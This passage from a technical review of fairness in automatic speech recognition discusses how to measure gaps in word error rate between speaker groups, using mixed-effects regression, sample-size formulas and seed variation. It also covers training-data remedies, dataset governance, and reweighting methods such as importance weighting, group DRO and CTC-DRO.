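Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of words in the reference transcript, $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group, and $x_{ij}$ contains other traits, such as age, with effects $\theta$. $r_i$ is how much harder or easier speaker $i$ is to transcribe than others in the group. If $\sigma = 0.4$, about one speaker in six has at least 1.5 times the typical error rate. For speakers who are otherwise alike, the ratio of two groups' error rates is $e^{\mu_1 - \mu_2}$.

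Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with no true gap, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the ordinary bootstrap found a "significant" gap in 42.6% of trials and the regression found one in 5.2%, close to the 5% that a correct method should give. In another simulation, a factor other than group membership raised errors by about 11% and affected 90% of the recordings in one group but 10% in the other. The ordinary bootstrap then found a false gap in 83.3% of trials. The regression, which included this factor, found one in 5.1%.

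The method also changed a result on real speech. LibriSpeech has two test sets, an easier one with 40 speakers and a harder one with 33. With the ordinary method, men's WER was significantly lower than women's on the easier set, by 14%, and significantly higher on the harder set, by 34%. The regression treats the data as coming from a few dozen people instead of as thousands of separate recordings. It gave similar estimates, but its much wider intervals included zero difference on both sets, so the two results no longer contradict each other.

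The regression can also make a gap look larger. Veliche and colleagues applied it to the results of one of Meta's recognisers on Fair-Speech. The WERs were 4.90% for Black speakers and 4.03% for white speakers, a ratio of 1.2, but the regression estimated a ratio of about 2. One likely reason is that the regression compares typical speakers, whereas a few people with very high error rates can considerably raise a group's ordinary WER. Both ratios are useful, but they measure different things. The Poisson model assumes fairly regular variation between recordings, so it fits badly when a recogniser gets stuck in a loop and adds hundreds of words to a single transcript.

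*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simpler first step, calculating each speaker's WER and then averaging over speakers. If one person says 900 words with a WER of 5% and another says 100 words with a WER of 45%, the WER over all words is 9%, but the average over the two people is 25%.

They also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

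$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the gap researchers hope to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between speakers, and the two $z$ values depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and missing a real gap. With a standard deviation of 15 points and the usual risks of 5% and 20%, detecting a gap of 10 points requires about 35 speakers per group, or 28 if the test looks for a gap in only one direction. Detecting a gap of 5 points requires four times as many. Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 white speakers but only 22 Pacific Islander and 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, too few to reliably detect moderate gaps for those two groups.

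Herron and colleagues also make a riskier recommendation, which is to remove speakers with extreme error rates because those rates may reflect something peculiar to the person or the recording. Some speakers in Fair-Speech have an average WER above 100%. But a product does the most harm to the people it fails completely, so a study should at least report how many speakers it removed from each group.

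### Gender gaps that come and go

Research on gender shows that a measured gap can be unstable. *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) compared 80 speakers, eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. In the videos, speakers describe where they are from and read a list of words that vary between dialects. The captions had a significantly higher WER for women than for men, and the difference was largest in New Zealand and New England.

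To test whether women's higher pitch was responsible, Tatman recorded one woman reading the list and shifted the pitch up and down in steps of 20 hertz. The captions for the seven versions contained nine errors in 434 words, and pitch had no significant effect. However, the test could hardly have detected an effect with so few errors, and it used a single, careful speaker.

A follow-up in the same year, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), compared YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech across four American dialects. It did not replicate the gender gap, as neither system's WER differed reliably between men and women. The WER of YouTube's captions did differ by dialect and race.

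The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The follow-up covered only American dialects, so it left out New Zealand, where the gap had been among the largest. Google may also have improved the captions in the meantime, and the first result may have been partly chance, since each combination of region and gender had only eight speakers with one recording each. In Biometric Update's *Gender equality in speech recognition inherently challenging*, Tatman says that noise such as a fan or traffic masks women's speech more easily than men's. If so, a gender gap could appear in noisy home videos and disappear in cleaner recordings.

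Later studies also disagree. Herron and colleagues list some that found higher error rates for women, some that found higher rates for men, and some in which the direction varied between subgroups. One of the largest gaps is on Fair-Speech, where Veliche and colleagues found that Whisper small had a WER of 13.3% for men and 5.2% for women. They suggest this may be because women tend to speak in a more standard way.

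Another explanation is that Fair-Speech contains more recordings from men than from women among its Black speakers, and more from women than from men among its Asian speakers. Suppose, for example, that gender has no effect on WER, which is 12% for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else. If half of the men but only a fifth of the women are Black, the men's average WER is still 8% and the women's 5.6%.

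Herron and colleagues therefore used Whisper medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0 to compare speakers who differed in one recorded trait and shared all the others. The overall differences by gender and age disappeared, but Black speakers still had a higher WER. The comparison also helped explain why native English speakers had a higher WER than other speakers in Fair-Speech. When the researchers divided the native speakers by ethnicity, only Black speakers had a clearly higher WER.

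Ginjala and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested the same nine recognisers on both datasets and found a gender ratio of up to 2.42 on Fair-Speech but at most 1.12 on Common Voice. The different mix of people in the two datasets explains this better than their suggestion that Fair-Speech's supposedly identical sentences reveal effects of men's and women's voices.

Herron and colleagues go too far, however, when they conclude that gender, age and income have no broad effect. Fair-Speech classifies its 593 speakers by gender (two groups), age (four), ethnicity (seven), income (three) and whether they are native speakers, which makes 336 possible combinations. With fewer than two people per combination on average, a study can easily miss a real difference. Women also had a much higher WER than men in some combinations and a much lower one in others.

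The age result provides a check on other datasets. Voices change little in middle age, so a large difference between, say, people aged 31 to 45 and those aged 46 to 65 suggests that the groups differ in some other way.

### Who belongs to a group

Combinations of traits matter because an average can hide high error rates among people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, but each further division leaves fewer speakers. Herron and colleagues found that Whisper's WER was highest for a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, even though the overall WER for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders was much lower than for Black speakers. They warn that such a result may be false, since Fair-Speech has only 22 Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. *FairLENS* (2024) describes a test set designed to avoid this problem. The set has more than 2,300 participants and over 300 hours of audio, and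 its developers tried to balance combinations of sex, age, race and accent.

The participants in Fair-Speech and FairLENS described themselves, which is better than having researchers guess. Tatman did not guess the race of the people in her videos. But ethnicity is only a rough guide to how someone speaks. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and Fair-Speech puts people of East Asian and South Asian descent in one category. Skin tone, which is labeled in an earlier dataset that Veliche and colleagues mention, Casual Conversations, is even less directly related to speech. Herron and colleagues recommend looking for the cause of a gap by measuring speech directly, for example its speed or its density of dialect features.

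The meaning of a gap also depends on the speaking task. Having everyone read the same script isolates pronunciation, but it underestimates the gap that a group's members experience if their everyday vocabulary or grammar causes errors. Natural conversation includes those errors, but it also includes differences in topic that may be unrelated to dialect. Fair-Speech falls in between because its speakers answer the same prompts in their own words. Researchers can also match speakers on other traits, as Koenecke and colleagues did with age and gender, but Liu and colleagues object that matching discards informative recordings, and sometimes no good match exists.

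The reference transcript can also change the result. For example, if the transcriber writes the phrase "he a pastor" from the 2020 audit exactly as spoken, a recogniser that returns "he is a pastor" makes one error in three words. If the transcriber adds "is", the same output has no errors, and a recogniser that correctly returns "he a pastor" makes one error in four words. Standardising grammar in the reference therefore penalises recognisers that transcribe a dialect accurately and rewards those with a strong prior for standard English. No study appears to have measured how much of the reported racial gap comes from this practice.

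Fair-Speech avoids this problem by keeping colloquial and repeated words as spoken, but an expert who checked 200 of its transcripts found an error rate of 1.47%. That is more than half of Qwen3-ASR's WER of 2.79% for white speakers. If mistakes in the references added 1.47 points to both groups' WERs, the true rates would be about 7.0% and 1.3%, and the ratio would be 5.3 instead of 3.0. But if the mistakes were mostly in Black speakers' transcripts, the true ratio would be lower than 3.0. As recognisers approach the accuracy of the reference transcripts, the ratio between groups' WERs becomes less reliable.

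### Training the same model again

Most studies test one trained copy of each model. A number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how much these choices affect group differences. They started from the smaller Granite Speech model and trained its connecting network and some weights added to its language model on 460 hours of audiobooks. They did this six times, changing only the seed.

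On audiobooks kept out of training, the six copies had WERs within 0.04 points of each other, but on Common Voice they differed by up to 8.57 points. The WER for Black speakers on Fair-Speech varied by 4.68 points across the copies, while the ordinary confidence interval for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide. A developer who checked only the audiobook results would have had no reason to prefer one copy over another.

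The experiment also tests the claim that stronger audio compression widens accent gaps, which was previously based on a comparison of three very different models. This time Ginjala and colleagues varied the compression in one model and kept the training data the same. In a balanced comparison of three compression levels and three seeds, compression accounted for 1.1% of the variation in the normalised gap between accents, and the seed accounted for 91%. For ethnicity, the figures were 8.3% and 85.3%. Compression accounted for about 90% of the variation for age and gender, but stronger compression raised the max/min ratio for one and lowered it for the other. The study therefore does not support the original claim about accents.

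With 460 hours of audiobook recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, that fell to 6. Training on far more data might reduce the differences between copies further, though they might be larger if the copies were trained from scratch instead of starting from the same pretrained weights.

Ginjala and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from the variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and chance alone produces a difference above $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $2.77\,s$, only 5% of the time. For ethnicity on Fair-Speech, this threshold is 0.30 for the normalised gap and 0.77 for the max/min ratio. Whisper large-v3, Qwen3-ASR and the larger Granite model have ratios of 3.13, 3.03 and 2.28. Only the difference between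 Whisper and Granite, 0.85, exceeds the threshold.

The threshold comes from six copies of one model trained on little data, so it may be quite wrong for these three. It also applies only to conclusions about a design or training method. Someone who downloads Qwen3-ASR gets one particular set of weights, and a second training run would not change the gap for those weights.

### Errors that matter more than others

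All of these measures weight every word equally, as WER does, so two systems, or two groups of speakers, can have the same score but very different chances of success. For example, Parakeet and Whisper large-v3 had similar WERs on Voice Code Bench, the Open ASR Leaderboard's collection of workplace recordings. But Parakeet lost about 314 of the 1,482 critical values and Whisper about 188, calculated from the percentages that Zhong and Bezzam report.

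The language model judge accepts any form from which the value can be recovered, such as the option "--dry-run" written in symbols or spelled out unambiguously. This avoids penalising harmless formatting differences, but it makes the score depend on the judge's decisions. Anyone can check those decisions, because the recordings, the scoring code and the judge's weights are public.

The 300 recordings contain about five values each, and values from the same recording are not independent. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between them, a difference of 8.5 points would be far larger than chance would normally produce. The announcement gives no results by speaker group, so we don't know whether transcription loses critical values more often for some accents than for others. A test of this would need enough speakers in each group, like any other group comparison. It would also have to give each group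 similar values to say, since a long file path is harder to transcribe than a date.

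## Adding broader training data

The most direct way to reduce a group's errors is to train the recogniser on more speech like theirs. How much this helps depends on how much of that speech it has already had. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper's WER in each language with the hours of transcribed speech it had in that language. They used FLEURS, a collection of Wikipedia sentences that native speakers read aloud in 102 languages. WER halved for every 16-fold increase in hours, which corresponds to

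$$\text{WER} \approx a\,h^{-1/4}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours and $a$ is a constant. By this rule, another 100 hours would lower the WER by 45% for a language that has 10 hours, and by 0.25% for a language that has 10,000.

The rule accounts for most of the variation between languages (a squared correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms), but Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than it predicts. Radford and colleagues suggest that these languages may gain less from the mostly Indo-European training data, that Whisper's method of splitting text into pieces may suit them poorly, or that their data may be lower in quality. The rule compares whole languages, so it may not hold for accents or speech disorders.

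### More hours and more variety

Radford and colleagues also trained one medium-sized model on random samples of Whisper's data. Each sample had roughly the same mix of speech as the full collection, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more data of the same kind.

| Hours of training data | English, average WER (%) | Other languages and English, average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
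| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The first 10,000 extra hours more than halved the English error rate, while the last 627,000 lowered it by one percentage point. Radford and colleagues thought the model might have been too small or trained too briefly to use all the data, or that English recognition was approaching the limit of human accuracy. An average over 12 test sets can't show whether recognition of particular accents was still improving.

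Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* tests the effect of varied training data. Meta trained one CTC model only on MMS-lab, a collection of mostly religious readings in more than 1,000 languages. It trained other models on a broad mix of collections, leaving out a different collection each time, and tested each model on the collection left out. The table gives the character error rate (CER), which is calculated like WER but counts characters instead of words.

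| Test collection | Religious readings only, CER (%) | Broad mix without the test collection, CER (%) | Broad mix with it, CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (MLS) | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Wikipedia sentences (FLEURS) | 35.7 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| Volunteers reading aloud (Common Voice) | 43.4 | 33.5 | 19.6 |

The religious readings covered every language in these tests, but the model trained on them lacked other voices, subjects and recording conditions. The broad mix also had more hours of speech, which may explain part of its advantage, though every model trained for the same number of steps. *OLMoASR* (2025) similarly argues, based on earlier attempts to reproduce Whisper with academic datasets, that the composition of the data is central to robustness even when the model's design improves.

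Total hours of training data can be a poor guide to accuracy in a given language. Qwen3-ASR's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio, about eight times as much as Whisper large-v3. *Emilia2* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3-ASR model was slightly better than Whisper on 12 FLEURS languages, with an average error of 4.9% against 5.3%, but clearly worse on a broader set of 30 languages, at 12.6% against 8.2%. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* gives the same Qwen3-ASR model a WER of 3.4% for English and 34.2% for Hungarian. The Qwen and Whisper models differ in more than their data, but the extra 35 million hours evidently did not make up for whatever Qwen3-ASR lacked in its weaker languages.

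### Large collections and the languages they leave behind

Collections this large are usually weakly labelled, meaning that developers take audio and its existing text from the internet without having people check each pair. This is cheap, but it can let large errors through. Whisper's training data for translation into English seemed to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh, more than of French or Spanish. Most of the supposed Welsh was English that the language detector had misidentified.

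Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, uses several kinds of data to cover more than 1,600 languages. Its developers first trained the encoder on about 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio, then trained the recogniser on transcribed speech. The largest version has an average character error rate (CER) of 3.1% on 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and of 18.0% on 546 languages with less than 10 hours. Only 195 of those 546 have a CER below 10%, so the model gets at least one character in ten wrong in most of the languages it covers with so little transcribed speech.

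Languages with similar amounts of data can also differ enormously, as these examples for the same version show.

| Language | Transcribed hours | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Puno Quechua | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Upper Sorbian | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Aja | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Ahlon | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 6.5 | 26.8 |
| Eloyi | 7.6 | 38.9 |

Some of these languages probably benefit from related languages in the data, and some test recordings are probably easier than others. Either way, the number of hours would not have predicted a difference between 1% and 39%.

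On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper supports, Omnilingual ASR has an average CER of 5.6%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3, and it does better in 65 of those languages. However, Omnilingual ASR was trained on the FLEURS training set, while Whisper's developers tested Whisper without training on FLEURS. In the experiment with omitted collections, leaving FLEURS out of the training data raised the CER on FLEURS from 12% to 21%, so training on FLEURS may account for much of the lead.

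Models from 2026 still perform very unevenly across languages. *FireRedAudio* (2026) compares the general audio model of that name with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on FLEURS. The table gives their WER in percent for some languages.

| Language | FireRedAudio | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 7.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Lithuanian | 13.9 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
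| Lingala | 10.3 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Māori | 17.8 | 26.9 | 33.1 |
| Ganda | 24.1 | 51.0 | 43.3 |
| Luo | 29.0 | 59.4 | 40.0 |
| Amharic | 29.2 | 93.8 | 17.5 |

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives the Qwen model an average word error rate of 6.6% on FLEURS, compared with 7.3% for Gemini. Qwen's error rates for Luo and Amharic are so high that this average almost certainly covers far fewer than 102 languages. An Amharic speaker who chose Qwen for its lower average would find nearly every word transcribed incorrectly, although Gemini transcribes Amharic fairly well.

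Small amounts of data can help a great deal where a large collection has gaps. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, trained a separate version of Whisper large-v3 for each of the 102 languages, using at most 100 hours per language. The median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. The languages that Whisper handled worst, such as Amharic and Maltese, improved most, while English, French and Russian improved little or not at all. The training and test recordings came from the same collections, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. Versions trained on FLEURS alone made about 15% more errors on Common Voice than versions trained on both collections.

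### Recording the missing speakers

The internet has little usable speech from many groups, so someone has to record more. The Omnilingual team worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers of more than 300 languages. The team planned to record ten people per language for an hour each. Speakers answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances, and they could skip questions or go off topic.

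To measure the value of these recordings and others made for the project, the team trained the largest model with and without them. For languages with no other transcribed data, adding them cut the CER on similar speech from 47.0% to 22.6%. The drop was larger, from 39.5% to 11.5%, for 13 languages that other collections already covered. Those collections consist mostly of clean recordings of people reading, whereas the new ones contain spontaneous speech and everyday noise. This is some of the best evidence that training data can include a group and still lack the kind of speech its members use.

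Google's Project Euphonia has done similar work for people with speech disorders since 2019. By 2021 it had collected more than a million recordings from over 1,000 people, who agreed to let Google use them for research, but the collection is not public. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024), Jimmy Tobin and colleagues at Google added about 1,000 hours of disordered speech to the training of a general recogniser. The recordings made up less than 1% of the training data, but the WER fell by 33% on prompted phrases and by 26% on spontaneous conversation. This closed 64% of the gap between the general recogniser and models adapted to each speaker. The rest of the gap may reflect how much people with speech disorders differ from one another.

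The Speech Accessibility Project makes its recordings more widely available, sharing them with companies and researchers who sign an agreement on their use. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs the project with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and pays participants. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe the first release in *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*. A recogniser had a WER of 3.4% for typical speakers and 36.3% for people with Parkinson's disease. Further training on recordings of 211 people with Parkinson's lowered the WER to 23.7% for those not in the training data, still about seven times the rate for typical speakers. In a 2025 competition that used more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with various disabilities, the best team achieved a WER of 8.1%, though on different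 test recordings.

Project Elevate Black Voices collected recordings of African American English. Google funded it, and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, ran it. According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), more than 530 African Americans in 32 states answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" for three weeks and received up to $599 each. A Black-owned company transcribed the 600 hours of recordings.

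According to Howard University, Google could not simply use recordings from its own products because they contain little natural African American English, as many Black users have learned to change how they speak to a machine. This is evidence for one half of the feedback loop described earlier, in which users who adapt leave less natural speech to train the next version on.

There appears to be no published figure for how much the 600 hours have improved any recogniser. The closest evidence is in *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE* (Akomoize, Aryal and Washington, 2026), which describes ongoing work at Howard to train recognisers on a collection of more than 200 hours of spoken answers to questions. The paper reports a lower WER but gives no numbers.

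### Models for children's speech

DrivenData's project on children's speech reports results by age. With funding from the Gates Foundation, it combined existing recordings with 253 hours of newly annotated speech, then ran a competition with more than 800 participants. The word model it released in 2026 is Qwen3-ASR trained further on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. A second model transcribes individual speech sounds, and its baseline is PhoneticXeus, a leading open model.

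| Age | Word model, WER (%) | Sound model, error (%) | PhoneticXeus, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31 | 36 | 66 |
| 5–7 | 11 | 32 | 52 |
| 8–11 | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| 12 and over | 5 | 16 | 42 |

DrivenData compared the word model with Whisper and with KidWhisper, a version of Whisper trained on a small amount of children's speech. The word model had the lowest WER at every age and made roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives.

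It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the children's recordings, because the new model and its baselines started from different recognisers. Testing the original Qwen3-ASR on the same recordings would separate the benefit of the new data from that of a better starting point.

### Synthetic and altered speech

Recording thousands of people is slow, so developers can instead alter existing speech or generate new speech. A program can shift the formants of an adult's voice upward to imitate a child's shorter vocal tract. The transcript stays correct, but the recording keeps the adult's pronunciation, so it won't include a child's "pasketti" for "spaghetti". A speech synthesiser can produce new pronunciations, but it must first learn them, usually from real recordings of the same group.

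In *Synthesizing Dysarthric Speech Using Multi-Speaker TTS for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Mohammad Soleymanpour and colleagues (2022) built a synthesiser with controls for the severity of dysarthria and for added pauses, then trained an older type of recogniser with and without its output. The synthetic speech improved the word error rate by 12.2%. Part of the gain depended on the two controls, which suggests that imitating the disorder helped, beyond the benefit of adding more speech.

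*Synthetic Cross-Accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Philipp Klumpp and colleagues (2023), converted recordings of American speakers into other accents and trained two recognisers on the converted speech. The training improved recognition of the imitated accents but not of others. Even for the imitated accents, it did not help a recogniser previously trained only on native speech. Synthetic speech can therefore add examples of accents already in developers' data, but it is a poor substitute for recording new ones.

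### Effects on other speakers

Training on one group can make a recogniser worse for others. Coats (2026), in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on 344 hours of interviews recorded in the southern United States between 1969 and 1983. On similar interviews, the WER fell by an average of 37%. The fine-tuned models also did better than OpenAI's originals on CORAAL, the collection of African American English, but generally did worse on Common Voice.

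The loss may have more to do with speaking style than with dialect, because Common Voice consists of people reading aloud, while the Southern interviews are conversations. Further training can also make recognition worse for the speakers it is meant to help. The BuzzASR models for Finnish and Marathi performed substantially worse than the original Whisper, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

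Mixing the new speech into a large, varied collection seems safer than training on it alone. In the Euphonia experiment, the recogniser's accuracy on standard speech did not decline significantly. Model size also matters. Radford and colleagues found that small models trained on many languages and tasks did worse in English than models trained on English alone with the same amount of computation, but the largest multilingual, multitask models did better. Developers can also change how much each group counts in training, but reweighting alone adds no new pronunciations.

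### Control of the recordings

Voice recordings can identify speakers, and a community may have reasons to distrust the companies that want them. When Google announced Elevate Black Voices, Heldreth (2023) wrote in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that Howard would own the dataset, control its licensing and share it with those looking to improve speech technology. On release, Howard allowed Google to use the data but otherwise limited access to researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities. Howard will consider outside requests later.

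These terms protect participants from uses they did not expect, but they also limit who benefits. Black users of another company's product gain nothing from the recordings while that company has no access to them. The Omnilingual team instead published its commissioned recordings for everyone, which lets a community build its own recogniser but makes it difficult to refuse a particular use later. Both projects paid their speakers, but payment does not settle who should be able to use the recordings.

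Some of DrivenData's recordings were too sensitive to give to competition entrants, so it retrained the winning approaches on them itself and published only the resulting models. Users benefit from those recordings without receiving them, but they have to trust DrivenData to keep the recordings safe.

### Standard spelling in the labels

Adding more speech from a group won't teach a recogniser the group's grammar if transcribers correct that grammar. Lin and colleagues describe how speech technology picks up, through its training data, the social norm that treats some varieties of a language as correct. If a transcriber writes "he a pastor" as "he is a pastor", the recogniser learns to add the "is" too.

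Automatic labels carry the same risk. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), Google researchers trained a classifier to find African American English in a large pool of recordings, then used an existing recogniser to transcribe what it found. This supplies far more speech than any recording project could, but wherever the existing recogniser replaces dialect grammar with standard forms, a new recogniser trained on its transcripts will learn to do the same.

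Careful human transcription can avoid this. Students transcribed the CORAAL interviews, a linguist revised their work, and the transcripts keep the dialect's grammar (*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, 2024). Such transcription takes time and training, which is perhaps why weakly labelled collections are so much larger.

Some languages have no single standard spelling, and inconsistent spelling was among the most frequent problems in the transcripts that the Omnilingual team commissioned. If a word has two spellings in use and the reference transcript has one, a recogniser that writes the other is marked wrong for a word it recognised correctly. Some of the high error rates for small languages may therefore reflect spelling. The team lets users specify the script when a language has more than one, but it accepted only languages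 with an established writing system, which leaves out communities that rarely write their language.

As with stuttering, the right label depends on what the transcript is for. DrivenData therefore has word labels for reading programs, which need the word a child meant, and phonetic labels for clinicians, who need the sounds the child made.

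## Changing the training objective and adapting the model

Recording new speech takes time and money, so developers also try to make better use of the speech they already have. They can give more weight during training to recordings from groups with little data, or adapt a trained recogniser to a particular speaker or recording.

### Importance weighting

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the recordings. Importance weighting corrects for the difference between that share and the group's share of the speech in actual use. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity behind it, written here for a loss $\ell$:

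$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \int \ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ell(x)\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often recording $x$ occurs in the training data and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in use. The two $p(x)$ terms cancel, so the weighted average over the training data equals the average loss in use.

Suppose Glaswegian speakers supply 2% of the training audio but 80% of the calls to a Glasgow call centre. Each of their recordings gets a weight of 0.80/0.02 = 40, and every other recording gets 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. These unequal weights make the average less reliable. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 1,000 recordings weighted this way count as about 31, so the model may learn the peculiarities of a few Glaswegian speakers.

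If the training data contain no Glaswegians, the weight would be 0.80/0, and there would be no recordings to apply it to. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted average is then always lower than the true loss, because it leaves out the missing group's loss. Training can lower the weighted average without improving the model for that group. Their remedy adds a few labelled examples from the missing group to the training data, so someone still has to collect them.

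Even when a group is present, the weights may have little lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photos of cats from dogs, weighting either animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data, networks with very different weights gave nearly the same results. The same happened when a language model learned to recognise paraphrases, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the finding on images.

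Weighting training examples matters when a model can't fit them all, because the weights affect which errors it makes. A network large enough to fit every example has almost no loss on any of them, and multiplying that loss by 40 still leaves it near zero. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect by adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values. But the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty, and nobody has a principled way to set the weights and the penalty together.

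None of these experiments used speech. A recogniser trained for only a few passes over a huge collection probably never fits it that closely, so weights may matter more in that case than when fine-tuning a large model on a few hours of audio.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Importance weighting also requires someone to know the mix of speakers in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead prepares the model for the least favourable mix. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss for group $g$, the goal is

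$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when the worst group has all the weight.

Giving all the weight to whichever group is currently worst would make training jump back and forth between groups. The weights therefore move gradually. The new weights maximise the weighted loss minus a penalty for moving away from the old ones:

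$$\max_q \; \sum_g q_g L_g - \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_g q_g \log\frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights adding up to 1, gives $\log(q_g/q_g^{\text{old}}) = \eta L_g + \text{constant}$, and so

$$q_g = \frac{q_g^{\text{old}}\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k q_k^{\text{old}}\, e^{\eta L_k}}$$

Each group's weight grows exponentially with its loss, at a rate set by $\eta$. The model then takes a training step on the weighted loss, and the cycle repeats. The table shows two updates for two groups, with invented losses and $\eta = 0.5$, which is much larger than the values used in practice.

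| Invented example | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | New weight, A | New weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Update 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Update 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In the first update, $0.5\,e^{0.5} = 0.82$ and $0.5\,e^{1.0} = 1.36$, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.38 for group A and 0.62 for group B. Training on these weights lowers group B's loss to 1.6 and raises group A's slightly. Group B still has the higher loss, so its weight grows again.

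The group weights stop changing only when the groups' losses are equal. If group B's loss stayed 1 above group A's, B would have 99% of the weight after ten updates. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026), which uses group DRO to pretrain a speech encoder, limits this by penalizing departures from equal weights.

Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly cause the same trouble for group DRO as for importance weighting. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to recognise hair colour in 162,770 photos of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training photos almost perfectly, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new photos. With a strong L2 penalty, which kept the networks from fitting the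 training photos exactly, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training, though group DRO's average accuracy was about two points lower.

### CTC loss and utterance length

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse performance. The CTC loss breaks this assumption because it also rises with the length of a recording. The probability of an alignment is a product with one factor for each encoder output, each below 1. If one alignment dominates and each of its symbols has a probability of 0.98, the loss is about 2 for a recording with 100 outputs and about 6 for one with 300.

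Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, even though Spanish was among the languages transcribed best. Dividing the loss by the length did not solve the problem. Some languages also keep a higher loss however long training lasts, for example because of their recording conditions, so their weight keeps growing, as group B's does in the example with the permanent difference.

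CTC-DRO makes two changes. It takes each batch from a single language, fills it with about 50 seconds of audio and adds up the losses, so that every language's loss covers the same amount of speech. It also divides the loss by the group's current weight plus a constant $\alpha$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\left(\eta\,\frac{L_g}{q_g+\alpha}\right)}{\sum_k q_k \exp\left(\eta\,\frac{L_k}{q_k+\alpha}\right)}$$

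The more weight a group has, the less a given loss adds to that weight. The weights settle where $L_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is the same for all groups. If two groups' losses stayed at 1 and 2 and $\alpha$ were 0.1, the weights would settle at 0.30 and 0.70, since 1/0.4 = 2/0.8. With ordinary group DRO, they would drift towards 0 and 1.

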